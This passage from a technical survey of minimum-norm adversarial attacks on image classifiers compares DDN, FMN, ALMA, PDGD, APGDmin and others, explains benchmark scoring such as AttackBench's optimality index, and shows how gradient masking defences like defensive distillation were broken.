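| Step | Radius | Class at this radius |
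|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | Changed |
| 2 | 0.9975 | Changed |
| 3 | 0.9476 | Original |
| 4 | 0.9950 | Changed |
| 5 | 0.9453 | Original |
| 6 | 0.9925 | Changed |

The best result after six steps is 0.9925, an excess of 4.5%. One decrease and one increase multiply the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 0.9975, so each pair of steps brings it slightly closer to the boundary. At step 40 the radius is 0.9512, an excess of 0.1%.

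In a real run, the attack has to find the direction while it adjusts the radius. The gradient steps turn the perturbation towards directions in which the network misclassifies more easily, so the radius can shrink further. Once the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, the gradient no longer turns it, even if that point is only locally the nearest.

With 100 steps, DDN's mean distance on an MNIST network was 1.46, compared with 1.40 for Carlini-Wagner, which used 54,000 gradients. On a CIFAR-10 network, DDN's mean distance was slightly smaller, at 0.150 compared with 0.154. Attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 5 seconds with DDN and half an hour with Carlini-Wagner.

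DDN's fixed starting radius wastes some steps. If the boundary is at 0.15, a typical distance for that CIFAR-10 network, the radius needs about 40 steps to get there from 1. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) estimates the radius instead. It comes from Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, and works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Until it finds a misclassified point, FMN sets

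$$\varepsilon=\|\delta\|_p+\frac{m(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_q},$$

which is the current size plus the linear formula's estimate of the remaining distance. After that, it shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does, but a shrinking step never leaves the radius above the smallest perturbation found so far. FMN also reduces γ during the run. Once γ has fallen to 0.005, the radius changes by only half a percent per step, so it can settle close to the boundary.

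FMN follows the gradient of the logit margin rather than cross-entropy, and it does not force the perturbation to have length ε. It only projects perturbations that are too large back to the allowed size. Pintor and colleagues found that DDN's constant rescaling makes it hard to explore in other norms, especially sparse ones. The projection depends on the norm:

- **ℓ∞:** limit every change to at most ε.
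- **ℓ2:** shorten the whole perturbation to length ε.
- **ℓ1:** apply soft thresholding, with the threshold that brings the sum of the changes down to ε.
- **ℓ0:** keep the ε largest changes and set the rest to zero.

FMN can start from the original image or from an image of another class. In the version that *HO-FMN* (2024) describes, the radius starts at infinity, so the attack can first look for a misclassified point without limiting the perturbation's size.

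### Adjusting the weight during the run

In the one-pixel example, the ideal weight is c = 0.4. At the boundary, t = 0.2, the size term t² has slope 0.4 and the margin has slope −1, so multiplying the margin by 0.4 makes the slopes of the two terms cancel. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier. An attack that moves its weight towards the multiplier as it runs does not need a separate search over c.

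Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, introduce such an attack, ALMA. It minimises

$$D(x+\delta,x)+P(h,\rho,\mu),$$

where D is the chosen distance and h is positive while the class is unchanged. To compute h, ALMA divides the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect. P is a smooth penalty whose slope at h = 0 is μ, the current estimate of the multiplier. The parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty rises. After each step, ALMA mixes the old μ with the slope of P at the current point:

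$$\mu\leftarrow 0.9\,\mu+0.1\,P'(h),\qquad P'(h)=\begin{cases}\mu+2\mu\rho h+\tfrac12\rho^2h^2 & h\ge 0,\\[2pt] \mu/(1-\rho h)^2 & h<0.\end{cases}$$

If μ = ρ = 1 and the image still has its original class with h = 0.5, the slope is 2.125 and μ rises to 1.11. If the image is instead misclassified with h = −0.5, starting from the same μ and ρ, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94. The penalty's weight therefore increases until the class changes, then decreases so that the perturbation can shrink.

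The textbook method nearly solves the whole minimisation before each update of μ, which is too slow for an attack with a few hundred steps. Updating μ at every step is faster but makes μ spike, and mixing smooths the spikes. On one MNIST image, the final ℓ2 distance was 1.71 with mixing and 2.13 without. The attack increases ρ by 20% if it has found no adversarial example yet and h has improved by less than 5% over ten steps.

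ALMA needs only the gradient of the distance, so it also works with measures of visual similarity that have no convenient projection. On CIFAR-10, its median ℓ2 distance over three networks was 0.38 after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.40 for Carlini-Wagner after about 78,000 steps. On an MNIST network trained for certified robustness, ALMA succeeded on every image and Carlini-Wagner on only 3%. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, FMN reached a smaller median distance than ALMA (3.54 compared with 3.69), but it failed on a few images.

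The primal-dual gradient descent attack (PDGD), by Matyasko and Chau, has a simpler rule for the weight. It raises the weight of the misclassification loss while the image keeps its original class and lowers it once the image is misclassified. The weight updates are multiplicative, so the weight stays positive. The perturbation follows the gradient of a smooth loss, log(1 + eᵐ), while the weight depends on whether the image is actually misclassified. Because the two updates use different functions, the theory guarantees only a weak form of equilibrium, not the minimal perturbation.

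PDGD also needs the gradient of the norm, which makes it slow for ℓ1 and useless for ℓ0, where that gradient is zero almost everywhere. The proximal version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then shrinks the perturbation with a step that depends on the norm. For ℓ1, this step is the same soft thresholding as in EAD. For ℓ0, it sets small changes to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so with a threshold of 0.1 the changes (0.5, 0.12, −0.05) become (0.5, 0.12, 0). For ℓ2, it scales down the whole perturbation, and for ℓ∞ it reduces the largest changes to a common magnitude. On colour images, PDPGD can treat the three values of a pixel as a group and count changed pixels instead of changed values.

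*σ-zero* (2024) makes the ℓ0 count itself smooth:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The sum is therefore close to the number of clearly changed values, but it has a gradient that the attack can follow. The attack alternates between looking for a misclassified point and reducing this sum. Each colour channel counts separately, so one changed colour pixel can count as three.

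### Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for a misclassified point within a preset radius ε. It repeatedly takes a small step that raises the network's loss, then projects the perturbation back into the allowed region. It does not minimize the perturbation's size, so one run shows only whether it succeeds at that radius.

Bisection can estimate the smallest radius at which PGD succeeds. It starts with an interval from 0 to a radius where PGD has succeeded, and runs PGD at the midpoint. The midpoint becomes the new upper end if the attack succeeds and the new lower end if it fails, and the process repeats. Seven runs narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.01.

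The trouble is that only the successes are proofs. If a class-changing perturbation exists at one radius, the same perturbation is allowed at every larger radius, but PGD may still miss it. Suppose the boundary distance is 0.3 and the search begins between 0 and 1:

| Run | ε | Result of PGD | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Success | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Failure, since no such perturbation exists | 0.25 to 0.5 |
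| 3 | 0.375 | Failure, although such perturbations exist | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | Success | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 5 | 0.4063 | Success | 0.375 to 0.4063 |

From run 3 on, the search never tests a radius below 0.375. Even if every later run succeeds, the result is at least 25% too large. Only the upper end of the final interval is a valid bound, however narrow the interval is. Repeating failed runs with new random starts, or testing a few radii below the supposed lower end, can expose the mistake.

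Rony and colleagues combined bisection with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. On CIFAR-10, APGD matched ALMA's median ℓ2 distance of 0.38, but it took about 5,300 forward and 5,300 backward passes per image, while ALMA took 1,000 of each. On MNIST, APGD's median distance averaged 2.52 over four networks, compared with 1.61 for ALMA. APGD did slightly better than ALMA on two of the four, so its large average comes from the other two. False failures during bisection could explain this result, but the comparison does not establish the cause.

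### APGDmin

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues introduced APGDmin, which changes the radius within a single APGD run. It supports ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and works as follows:

1. Set the first radius with the linear estimate of the boundary distance, as FMN does.
2. Take an APGD step and project the result into the current radius.
3. If the new point is misclassified, shrink the radius towards the size of the smallest perturbation found so far. Otherwise, expand it. The changes become smaller as the run goes on.
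4. Scale the step size by the same factor as the radius.
5. At checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example.

The scaling in part 4 keeps the step size in proportion to the radius. A step of 0.1 is reasonable within a radius of 0.5 but would overshoot the whole region if the radius were 0.05. Like APGD's ℓ1 version, APGDmin for ℓ1 changes only some of the input values at each step and projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that satisfy both the size limit and the pixel range.

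A failed attack affects APGDmin less than bisection, because the radius grows after the failure but can later shrink back to the value at which the attack failed. Late in the run the radius hardly changes, so the final radius can still be too large.

The table compares the attacks in this section. Costs depend on the settings, and one step usually means one forward and one backward pass.

| Attack | What it adjusts | Norms | Typical cost per image |
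|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Weight c, between runs | ℓ0, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 9 to 20 runs of up to 10,000 steps |
| EAD | Weight c, between runs | ℓ1 | 9 runs of up to 1,000 steps |
| DDN | Radius, at every step | ℓ2 | 100 to 1,000 steps |
| FMN | Radius, at every step | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 100 to 1,000 steps |
| ALMA | Weight μ, at every step | ℓ1, ℓ2, visual similarity | 100 to 1,000 steps |
| PDGD | Weight, at every step | ℓ2 | 500 steps |
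| PDPGD | Weight, at every step | ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 500 steps |
| σ-zero | Smoothed count of changes | ℓ0 | 500 steps |
| APGD with bisection | Radius, between runs | ℓ2 in the test above | About 5,300 steps on CIFAR-10 |
| APGDmin | Radius, during the run | ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ | 500 steps |

An attack's results depend on its implementation as well as its algorithm. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations and identified problems that kept many of them from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

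### Capped ℓ1 perturbations

ℓ1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few input values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (October 2026) tested the effect of capping the change to each value. They kept the usual ℓ1 budget and added the cap to APGD, FMN and SLIDE, another variant of PGD.

Every capped adversarial perturbation is also an ordinary ℓ1 perturbation, so its ℓ1 size is a valid upper bound on the minimal ℓ1 distance. But the smallest capped perturbation can be larger than the smallest uncapped one. In a linear classifier, for example, a cap can stop the attack from putting the whole change into the input with the largest weight.

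Adding a cap sometimes raised the success rate, which could not happen with a perfect search. On ResNet-50, APGD fooled the network on 88.7% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. After five runs each, the rates were 92.4% and 94.4%. The uncapped search was therefore missing perturbations that its budget allowed, and more runs recovered some of them. The cap may help by steering the attack away from poor solutions that rely on a few large changes.

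On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ1 budget of 4, a cap of 16/255 lowered APGD's success rate on ResNet-18 from 96.0% to 92.7%. Without a cap, APGD succeeded on 96.2% of 1,000 images and FMN on 95.7%, while AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, succeeded on 98.5%. For at least 2 to 3% of the images, APGD or FMN alone would therefore report an ℓ1 distance above 4, or none at all, when the true distance is at most 4.

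Capped runs thus cannot replace uncapped ones for estimating ℓ1 distances, but they are worth adding, with the smallest result kept for each image. The attack also has to apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished FMN perturbations to 16/255, only 3.8% still changed the class, compared with 91.9% when FMN applied the cap from the start.

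## How much attacks disagree on the same network

Suppose two attacks on the same image return perturbations of length 0.28 and 0.21. The boundary distance is then at most 0.21, so the longer result is at least 33% too large. The comparison doesn't show whether 0.21 is also too large. Even if both attacks had returned 0.21, the minimum could still be smaller, because both could have stopped at the same point or at different points equally far away.

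Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on an attack's excess. Write d_a(x) for the distance that attack a finds at image x. Then

$$\text{excess of attack } a\ \ge\ \frac{d_a(x)}{\min_b d_b(x)}-1 ,$$

where b runs over all the attacks tried. If every attack in the comparison is poor, the bound can be close to zero while the real excess is large.

Two attacks can have the same mean distance and still disagree on individual images. If one attack finds distances of 0.2 and 0.4 on two images, and another finds 0.4 and 0.2, both means are 0.3. But the true minimum distance is at most 0.2 for each image, so both attacks overestimate the true mean by at least 50%.

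### Four attacks on six networks

When Croce and Hein introduced FAB in 2020, they compared it with DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and the linear region attack, which searches a network's linear pieces one at a time. For each dataset they used a plain network, trained in the ordinary way, and two adversarially trained networks, one for ℓ∞ perturbations and one for ℓ2. Carlini-Wagner tried 40 values of its constant with up to 10,000 steps each, and FAB had 100 restarts of 100 steps. These were the mean ℓ2 distances:

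| Network | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Linear region | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| MNIST, ℓ2-trained | 3.10 | 2.35 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| CIFAR-10, plain | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, the mean perturbation sizes from the three slower attacks are within 0.02 of each other, and DeepFool's means are 30 to 33% larger than FAB's. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, DeepFool's mean is 4.4 times FAB's, and Carlini-Wagner's is 57% larger than FAB's.

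The gap between Carlini-Wagner and FAB on that network is wider than the difference between their means, because each mean covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. Croce and Hein also give robust accuracy at several values of ε, which counts an image as robust if the attack fails on it. Carlini-Wagner found no class-changing perturbation of length 3 or less for 46.8% of the images. If it had succeeded on every image, the robust accuracies they report would put its mean above 2.1. The reported mean is only 1.76 because it leaves out many failures.

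The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network also accounts for most of Carlini-Wagner's poor overall result in ℓ2. Across all six networks, with five values of ε for each, Carlini-Wagner gave a robust accuracy that was on average 9.7 percentage points higher than the best attack's. On the other five networks the average difference was 1.4 points, so a test on those alone would have made Carlini-Wagner look nearly as good as the best attack.

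Other attacks also sometimes beat FAB. On the same MNIST network, but with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.325, robust accuracy was 81.3% under FAB and 64.7% under PGD with 100 restarts. EAD's mean ℓ1 distance was slightly smaller than FAB's on both adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks (5.79 compared with 6.03, and 7.94 compared with 8.05), but much larger on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network (8.26 compared with 3.36).

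### The linear region attack

The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network came from a public challenge to find adversarial examples for it, and several attacks had made it look robust in ℓ2 as well. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, showed that it was not. Their linear region attack uses the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay on. It works as follows:

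1. Take a training image of another class and search along the line to the original image until the class changes.
2. Pick a random point near the best adversarial example so far, and record which units are on there.
3. Within the region where those units stay on and the others stay off, find the smallest class-changing perturbation. This is a convex problem, so it has no false minima.
4. Keep the result if it is smaller than the best so far, and go back to part 2.

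The attack examines 400 or 500 regions from each starting image. Checking every region would give the exact boundary distance, but there are far too many. As the solver works on a region, it computes a rising lower bound on the length of the smallest adversarial perturbation there. To save time, the attack moves on to another region once this bound exceeds the length of the smallest perturbation found so far.

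The table shows how far each attack lowered the ℓ2 robust accuracy of the MNIST network. The FAB results come from Croce and Hein's later comparison, and the row for 11 pooled attacks is an earlier result that Croce and colleagues cite.

| Attack | Robust accuracy at ε = 1.5 | Robust accuracy at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.2% | 91.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 steps | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 steps | 77.6% | 64.4% |
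| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 74.8% | 53.6% |
| Best of 11 earlier attacks per image | About 35% | – |
| Linear region attack | 25.8% | 3.2% |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 12.2% | 0.2% |

Running Carlini-Wagner for ten times as many steps barely improved its results, so getting the same answer from a longer run is weak evidence that the answer is right. Pooling 11 attacks helped much more, but at ε = 1.5 the pool still gave nearly three times the 12.2% robust accuracy that FAB later found, and even FAB's figure is only an upper bound.

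On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the linear region attack and Carlini-Wagner with 10,000 steps gave robust accuracies within one percentage point of each other in all 15 settings tested. Croce and colleagues suggest that these networks are easier to attack, so even weak attacks may find almost optimal perturbations. Because the two attacks search in very different ways, a shared mistake is less likely than with two versions of PGD, but still possible.

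The ranking of the other attacks changed from network to network. On an MNIST network trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness, Carlini-Wagner left ℓ2 robust accuracy at 66% for ε = 2, while PGD with 10,000 restarts left it at 18%. On the ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1.25, Carlini-Wagner was the stronger of the two, leaving 11% compared with 30% for PGD. On the plain and adversarially trained networks, the linear region attack was never more than five points worse than the best attack, but it took 150 hours for 500 images on the plain CIFAR-10 network, compared with 55 hours for the longer Carlini-Wagner runs and less than a minute for DeepFool.

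### Scoring attacks with equal budgets

Running times differ so much that it is hard to tell whether an attack wins because of its method or because it does more computation. *AttackBench* therefore limits every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It tests 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' own authors. The tests use five CIFAR-10 networks and four for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The paper reports 815 experiments, although its counts for the two datasets, 510 and 140, add up to 650.

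The benchmark wraps each network in code that counts the passes. Once an attack has used up its budget on an image, the code returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no further progress. The benchmark records the smallest class-changing perturbation that appeared during the run, even if the attack itself would have returned a later, larger one. Attacks that work at a fixed radius, such as APGD, search for the smallest successful radius in ten runs that share the 2,000 passes. Carlini-Wagner also has to fit its search over the constant into that budget, so the benchmark scores a much shorter attack than the one originally proposed.

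For each image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack serves as the reference. Together these smallest distances give a robustness curve ρ_*(ε), the best known estimate for that network. Let ε_max be the point where this curve reaches zero. For attack a with curve ρ_a, let A_a be the area under the curve from 0 to ε_max, and let A_* be the same area for the reference. The optimality index is

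$$I_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\max}-A_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\max}-A_*},$$

where ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean images. An attack that finds nothing leaves the curve at ρ(0) all the way to ε_max and scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1.

No attack scored 100% in any norm. Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, the highest scores were 98.4% for σ-zero in ℓ0, 93.2% for PDPGD in ℓ1, 92.9% for both DDN and APGD in ℓ2, and 97.6% for a targeted version of APGD in ℓ∞. Even the attacks with the best average scores therefore missed smaller perturbations that others found.

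The averages also obscure large differences between networks. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, FAB scored 96.9% in ℓ2 and ALMA 98.9%. On a network whose defence hides useful gradients, the same FAB code scored 1.2% and ALMA 37.6%, while APGD reached 95.8%. FAB still changed the class of 98.2% of the images, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. A high success rate with no limit on perturbation size is therefore weak evidence that an attack comes close to the minimum.

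Some of the lower scores are hard to interpret. On the undefended network, one version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward pass, and had a success rate of 5.2%. It can't have searched for a perturbation, so by the formula it should score about 0, but its listed ℓ2 score is 66.2%. Comparisons are safer between implementations that succeed on nearly every image.

### What the index hides

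A score of 96.7% sounds as if the attack's distances were about 3% too large. They can be further off than that. Suppose a network has a clean accuracy of 0.9, the reference curve reaches zero at ε_max = 1, and the areas are 0.32 for the attack and 0.30 for the reference. Then

$$I_a=\frac{0.9-0.32}{0.9-0.30}=\frac{0.58}{0.60}\approx 96.7\%.$$

The area under a whole robustness curve equals the mean distance if images the network already misclassifies count as zero. The attack's mean is therefore 0.32/0.30 − 1 = 6.7% larger than the reference. The gap is larger if some of the attack's perturbations are longer than ε_max, because the index excludes everything beyond that point.

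In general, the gap in the mean is

$$\frac{A_a}{A_*}-1=(1-I_a)\left(\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\max}}{A_*}-1\right).$$

In the example, the last bracket is 2, so each point missing from the index corresponds to two percentage points of distance. This factor depends heavily on the most robust image. If one image in a thousand had a distance of 3 instead of 1, the areas would grow by only 0.002, but ε_max would triple. The index would rise to 99.2%, although the mean distance would still be 6.6% too long. The same index can therefore correspond to different errors in distance on different networks.

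More importantly, the reference is the best known attack result, which may be larger than the true minimum. Suppose the area under the true curve in the example were 0.25. The reference mean would then be 20% too long and the attack's mean 28% too long, but the index would still be 96.7%. Adding an attack that found all the true minima, with ε_max unchanged, would lower the old attack's index to 89.2% even though its results had not changed. A score of 100% would mean only that no other attack in the pool had found a smaller perturbation for any image.

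### Different code for the same attack

Two implementations of the same attack can differ as much as two different attacks. In *AttackBench*, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% in ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default, while the original uses one. The extra starts used up the budget before the search reached smaller radii.

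The loss function mattered too. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original APGD, which used the cross-entropy loss, scored 36.2%. The version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% using the difference-of-logits ratio, a rescaled logit margin like the one in ALMA. The original implementation of an attack may therefore not have the best code or default settings for a given network.

On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, versions of Carlini-Wagner that succeeded on every image scored between 65.3% and 96.0% in ℓ2. The weakest stopped after about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, whereas the strongest used nearly all the passes allowed. For FMN, the original code scored 97.6% and the Foolbox library's version 66.2%, although both used nearly all the passes allowed.

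Some implementations of FAB and Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if any of its starting images is correctly classified.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that users should check an attack's implementation carefully before measuring a network's robustness with it. Readers therefore need to know the library, loss, number of restarts and budget, as well as the attack's name, to identify how a published distance was measured.

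### Choosing several attacks

No single attack is best on every image, so it makes sense to run several and keep the smallest result. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used the optimality index to decide which attacks to combine. They ran their seven solvers in the ordinary way, in targeted versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and, for the solvers that allow it, with five random restarts. Each run could use up to 1,000 queries (forward and backward passes). The smallest distance found for each image across all these runs served as the reference.

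Running everything is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper selection with a greedy method. It starts with no attacks. At each step it considers adding a run or giving an existing run more queries, and picks the change with the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{increase in the mean index}}{\text{number of added queries}} .$$

For example, if one change raises the mean index from 90% to 94% for 400 queries, and another raises it to 95% for 1,000 queries, the method picks the 400-query change. It stops when the total budget runs out or no change improves the index. Choosing one change at a time does not guarantee the best selection, but it avoids trying every combination. The method produced selections for budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, each extending the one before it.

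An attack that does well alone may add little to a combination. DDN tied for the top ℓ2 score on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 benchmark, but the greedy method allocated it no queries at any of the three budgets and selected ALMA, PDGD and two versions of APGDmin instead. Restarts took a large part of the budget in every norm.

Scionis and colleagues chose the attacks using 17 robust networks and tested the selection on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The mean index on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points.

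Scionis and colleagues compared their selections with AutoAttack, the standard test for robust networks and the basis of the RobustBench rankings. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order: APGD with two different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. AutoAttack tests one ε at a time and doesn't return a minimal distance, so to obtain a curve they ran it at about ten values of ε per network and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

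The table gives the results on the 13 held-out networks. The last two columns count the networks on which the 12,000-query selection did at least as well as AutoAttack, first on the index and then on robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual ε.

| Norm | AutoAttack, mean index | 4,000 queries, mean index | 12,000 queries, mean index | At least as good on the index | At least as good at the usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
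| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The comparison at the usual ε is more direct because it needs no interpolation. In ℓ2, the selection was clearly stronger. On one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.5, robust accuracy was 64.2% under AutoAttack and 62.7% under the selection, so AutoAttack missed perturbations within ε on at least 15 of the 1,000 images. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack did better on eight of the 13 networks, usually by a few tenths of a percentage point. On each of those eight, it must have found a perturbation within ε for at least one image where the selection found none.

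For a network with the proportions of the earlier example, an index of 99.6% would correspond to a mean distance about 0.8% longer than the reference. That is close agreement, but the reference comes entirely from a pool of gradient-based attacks. Scionis and colleagues note that such a pool does not reliably evaluate defences that hide gradients or contain non-differentiable parts. The index stays high if every attack in the pool fails in the same way.

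The same limit applies when comparing two networks by their attack curves. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network without running the remaining queries if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. More queries can only lower the new network's curve, so it would still lose this comparison. But the established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further. Proving that the established network is more robust at some ε would require a lower bound on its robust accuracy that exceeds the new network's upper bound.

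## Why an attack can stop far from the nearest boundary point

Most attacks use gradients to set their direction. If the gradients are zero, wrong or noisy, an attack may stop early or end at a distant part of the boundary. Attacks can also fail on networks with good gradients if they target the wrong class, take too few steps or contain a bug.

### Losses that saturate

Many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the network's probabilities. The softmax function computes these from the logits. With two classes and a logit margin m, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + eᵐ), and the loss and its gradient are

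$$L=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \nabla L=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\,\nabla m .$$

The loss gradient is the gradient of the margin m multiplied by the negative of the wrong class's probability. The smallest positive number a 32-bit float can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so this probability rounds to zero once m exceeds about 104.

Suppose a network has a margin of 2 at some image, and the margin's gradient has length 4. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it destroys the loss gradient:

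| Quantity | Original network | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2 | 200 |
| Length of the margin's gradient | 4 | 400 |
| Linear estimate of the boundary distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.12 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷, stored as 0 |
| Length of the loss gradient | 0.48 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁵, stored as 0 |

In the second network, the gradient of the loss is zero, so an attack on the loss cannot move. Taking the sign of the gradient, as PGD does for ℓ∞, does not help because the sign of zero is zero. An attack on the logit margin still has a useful gradient.

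Defensive distillation is the best-known case. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a way to make networks robust. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities, again dividing its logits by T.
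4. Use the second network without the division.

The second network compensates for the division by learning larger logits. With T = 100 on MNIST, the mean ℓ1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482. The success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, restored the gradients by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax. They also made two small changes to how the attack picks pixels. On a distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, although the modifications were designed for distilled networks.

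Carlini and Wagner's logit-margin attack, introduced the same year, succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. For the easiest wrong class, its mean ℓ2 distance was 1.7 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.36 on the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 the means were 0.36 and 0.17, respectively. Distillation may therefore have moved the boundary somewhat, but far less than the failed attacks suggested. DeepFool also fails on distilled networks if it linearises the probabilities instead of the logits. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after the logits were divided by T, which Carlini and Wagner could not explain.

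Saturation also occurs in networks without any defence. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, March 2026) describes it in networks trained for many epochs after their test loss reached its minimum. Points away from the decision boundary became increasingly likely to have tiny loss gradients, many of which the computer rounded to zero. The fast gradient sign method was then much less effective around points far from the training data. Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to the network's outputs having converged almost completely in those regions. They looked at the gradient of the loss, so the logit margin may still have had a useful gradient at the same points.

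### Components without useful gradients

Some defences make it hard for an attack to get a useful gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

A non-differentiable step in the network can stop a gradient-based attack early. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row stays the same until the value passes 0.7, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real network forwards but computes the gradient as if the encoding rose smoothly. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, BPDA lowered accuracy from 50% to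 0%. When the defence also included adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. Training against a weak attack had not made the network robust to a stronger one.

If a model changes the image or its own neurons at random, a single gradient can be misleading. Suppose the average slope for one pixel is 1, but each measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. One measurement has the right sign 54% of the time, while the average of 100 has the right sign 84% of the time. Attacks on randomised models therefore average over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Averaging ten gradients per step and fixing a numerical instability reduced accuracy to 0% at the same CIFAR-10 budget for a defence that randomly switches off neurons.

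**Very deep computations.** Before classifying an image, PixelDefend cleans it by running a generative model many times. Gradients can vanish when backpropagated through all these runs. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient for the cleaning step and lowered PixelDefend's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46% to 9%.

Adversarial training stood up to their attacks, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

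Even without randomness, a model's output can also be too irregular for its gradients to guide an attack. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can change which ones it keeps. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) averaged the loss over 2,000 random points around each image, took more steps and fixed a bug, which reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. APGD without averaging had reduced it only to 35% or 28%, depending on the loss function.

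A common shortcut is to attack the model without the component that obstructs the attack and hope the perturbation still works on the full model. This is especially risky with DeepFool, whose perturbations barely cross the boundary. Tested this way, a defence based on JPEG compression kept 74% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 1% by running PGD on the whole defence with approximate gradients.

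Gradient masking can occur in a fully differentiable model. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in such a model, caused by a few convolutional layers placed in front of a classifier.

### The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network

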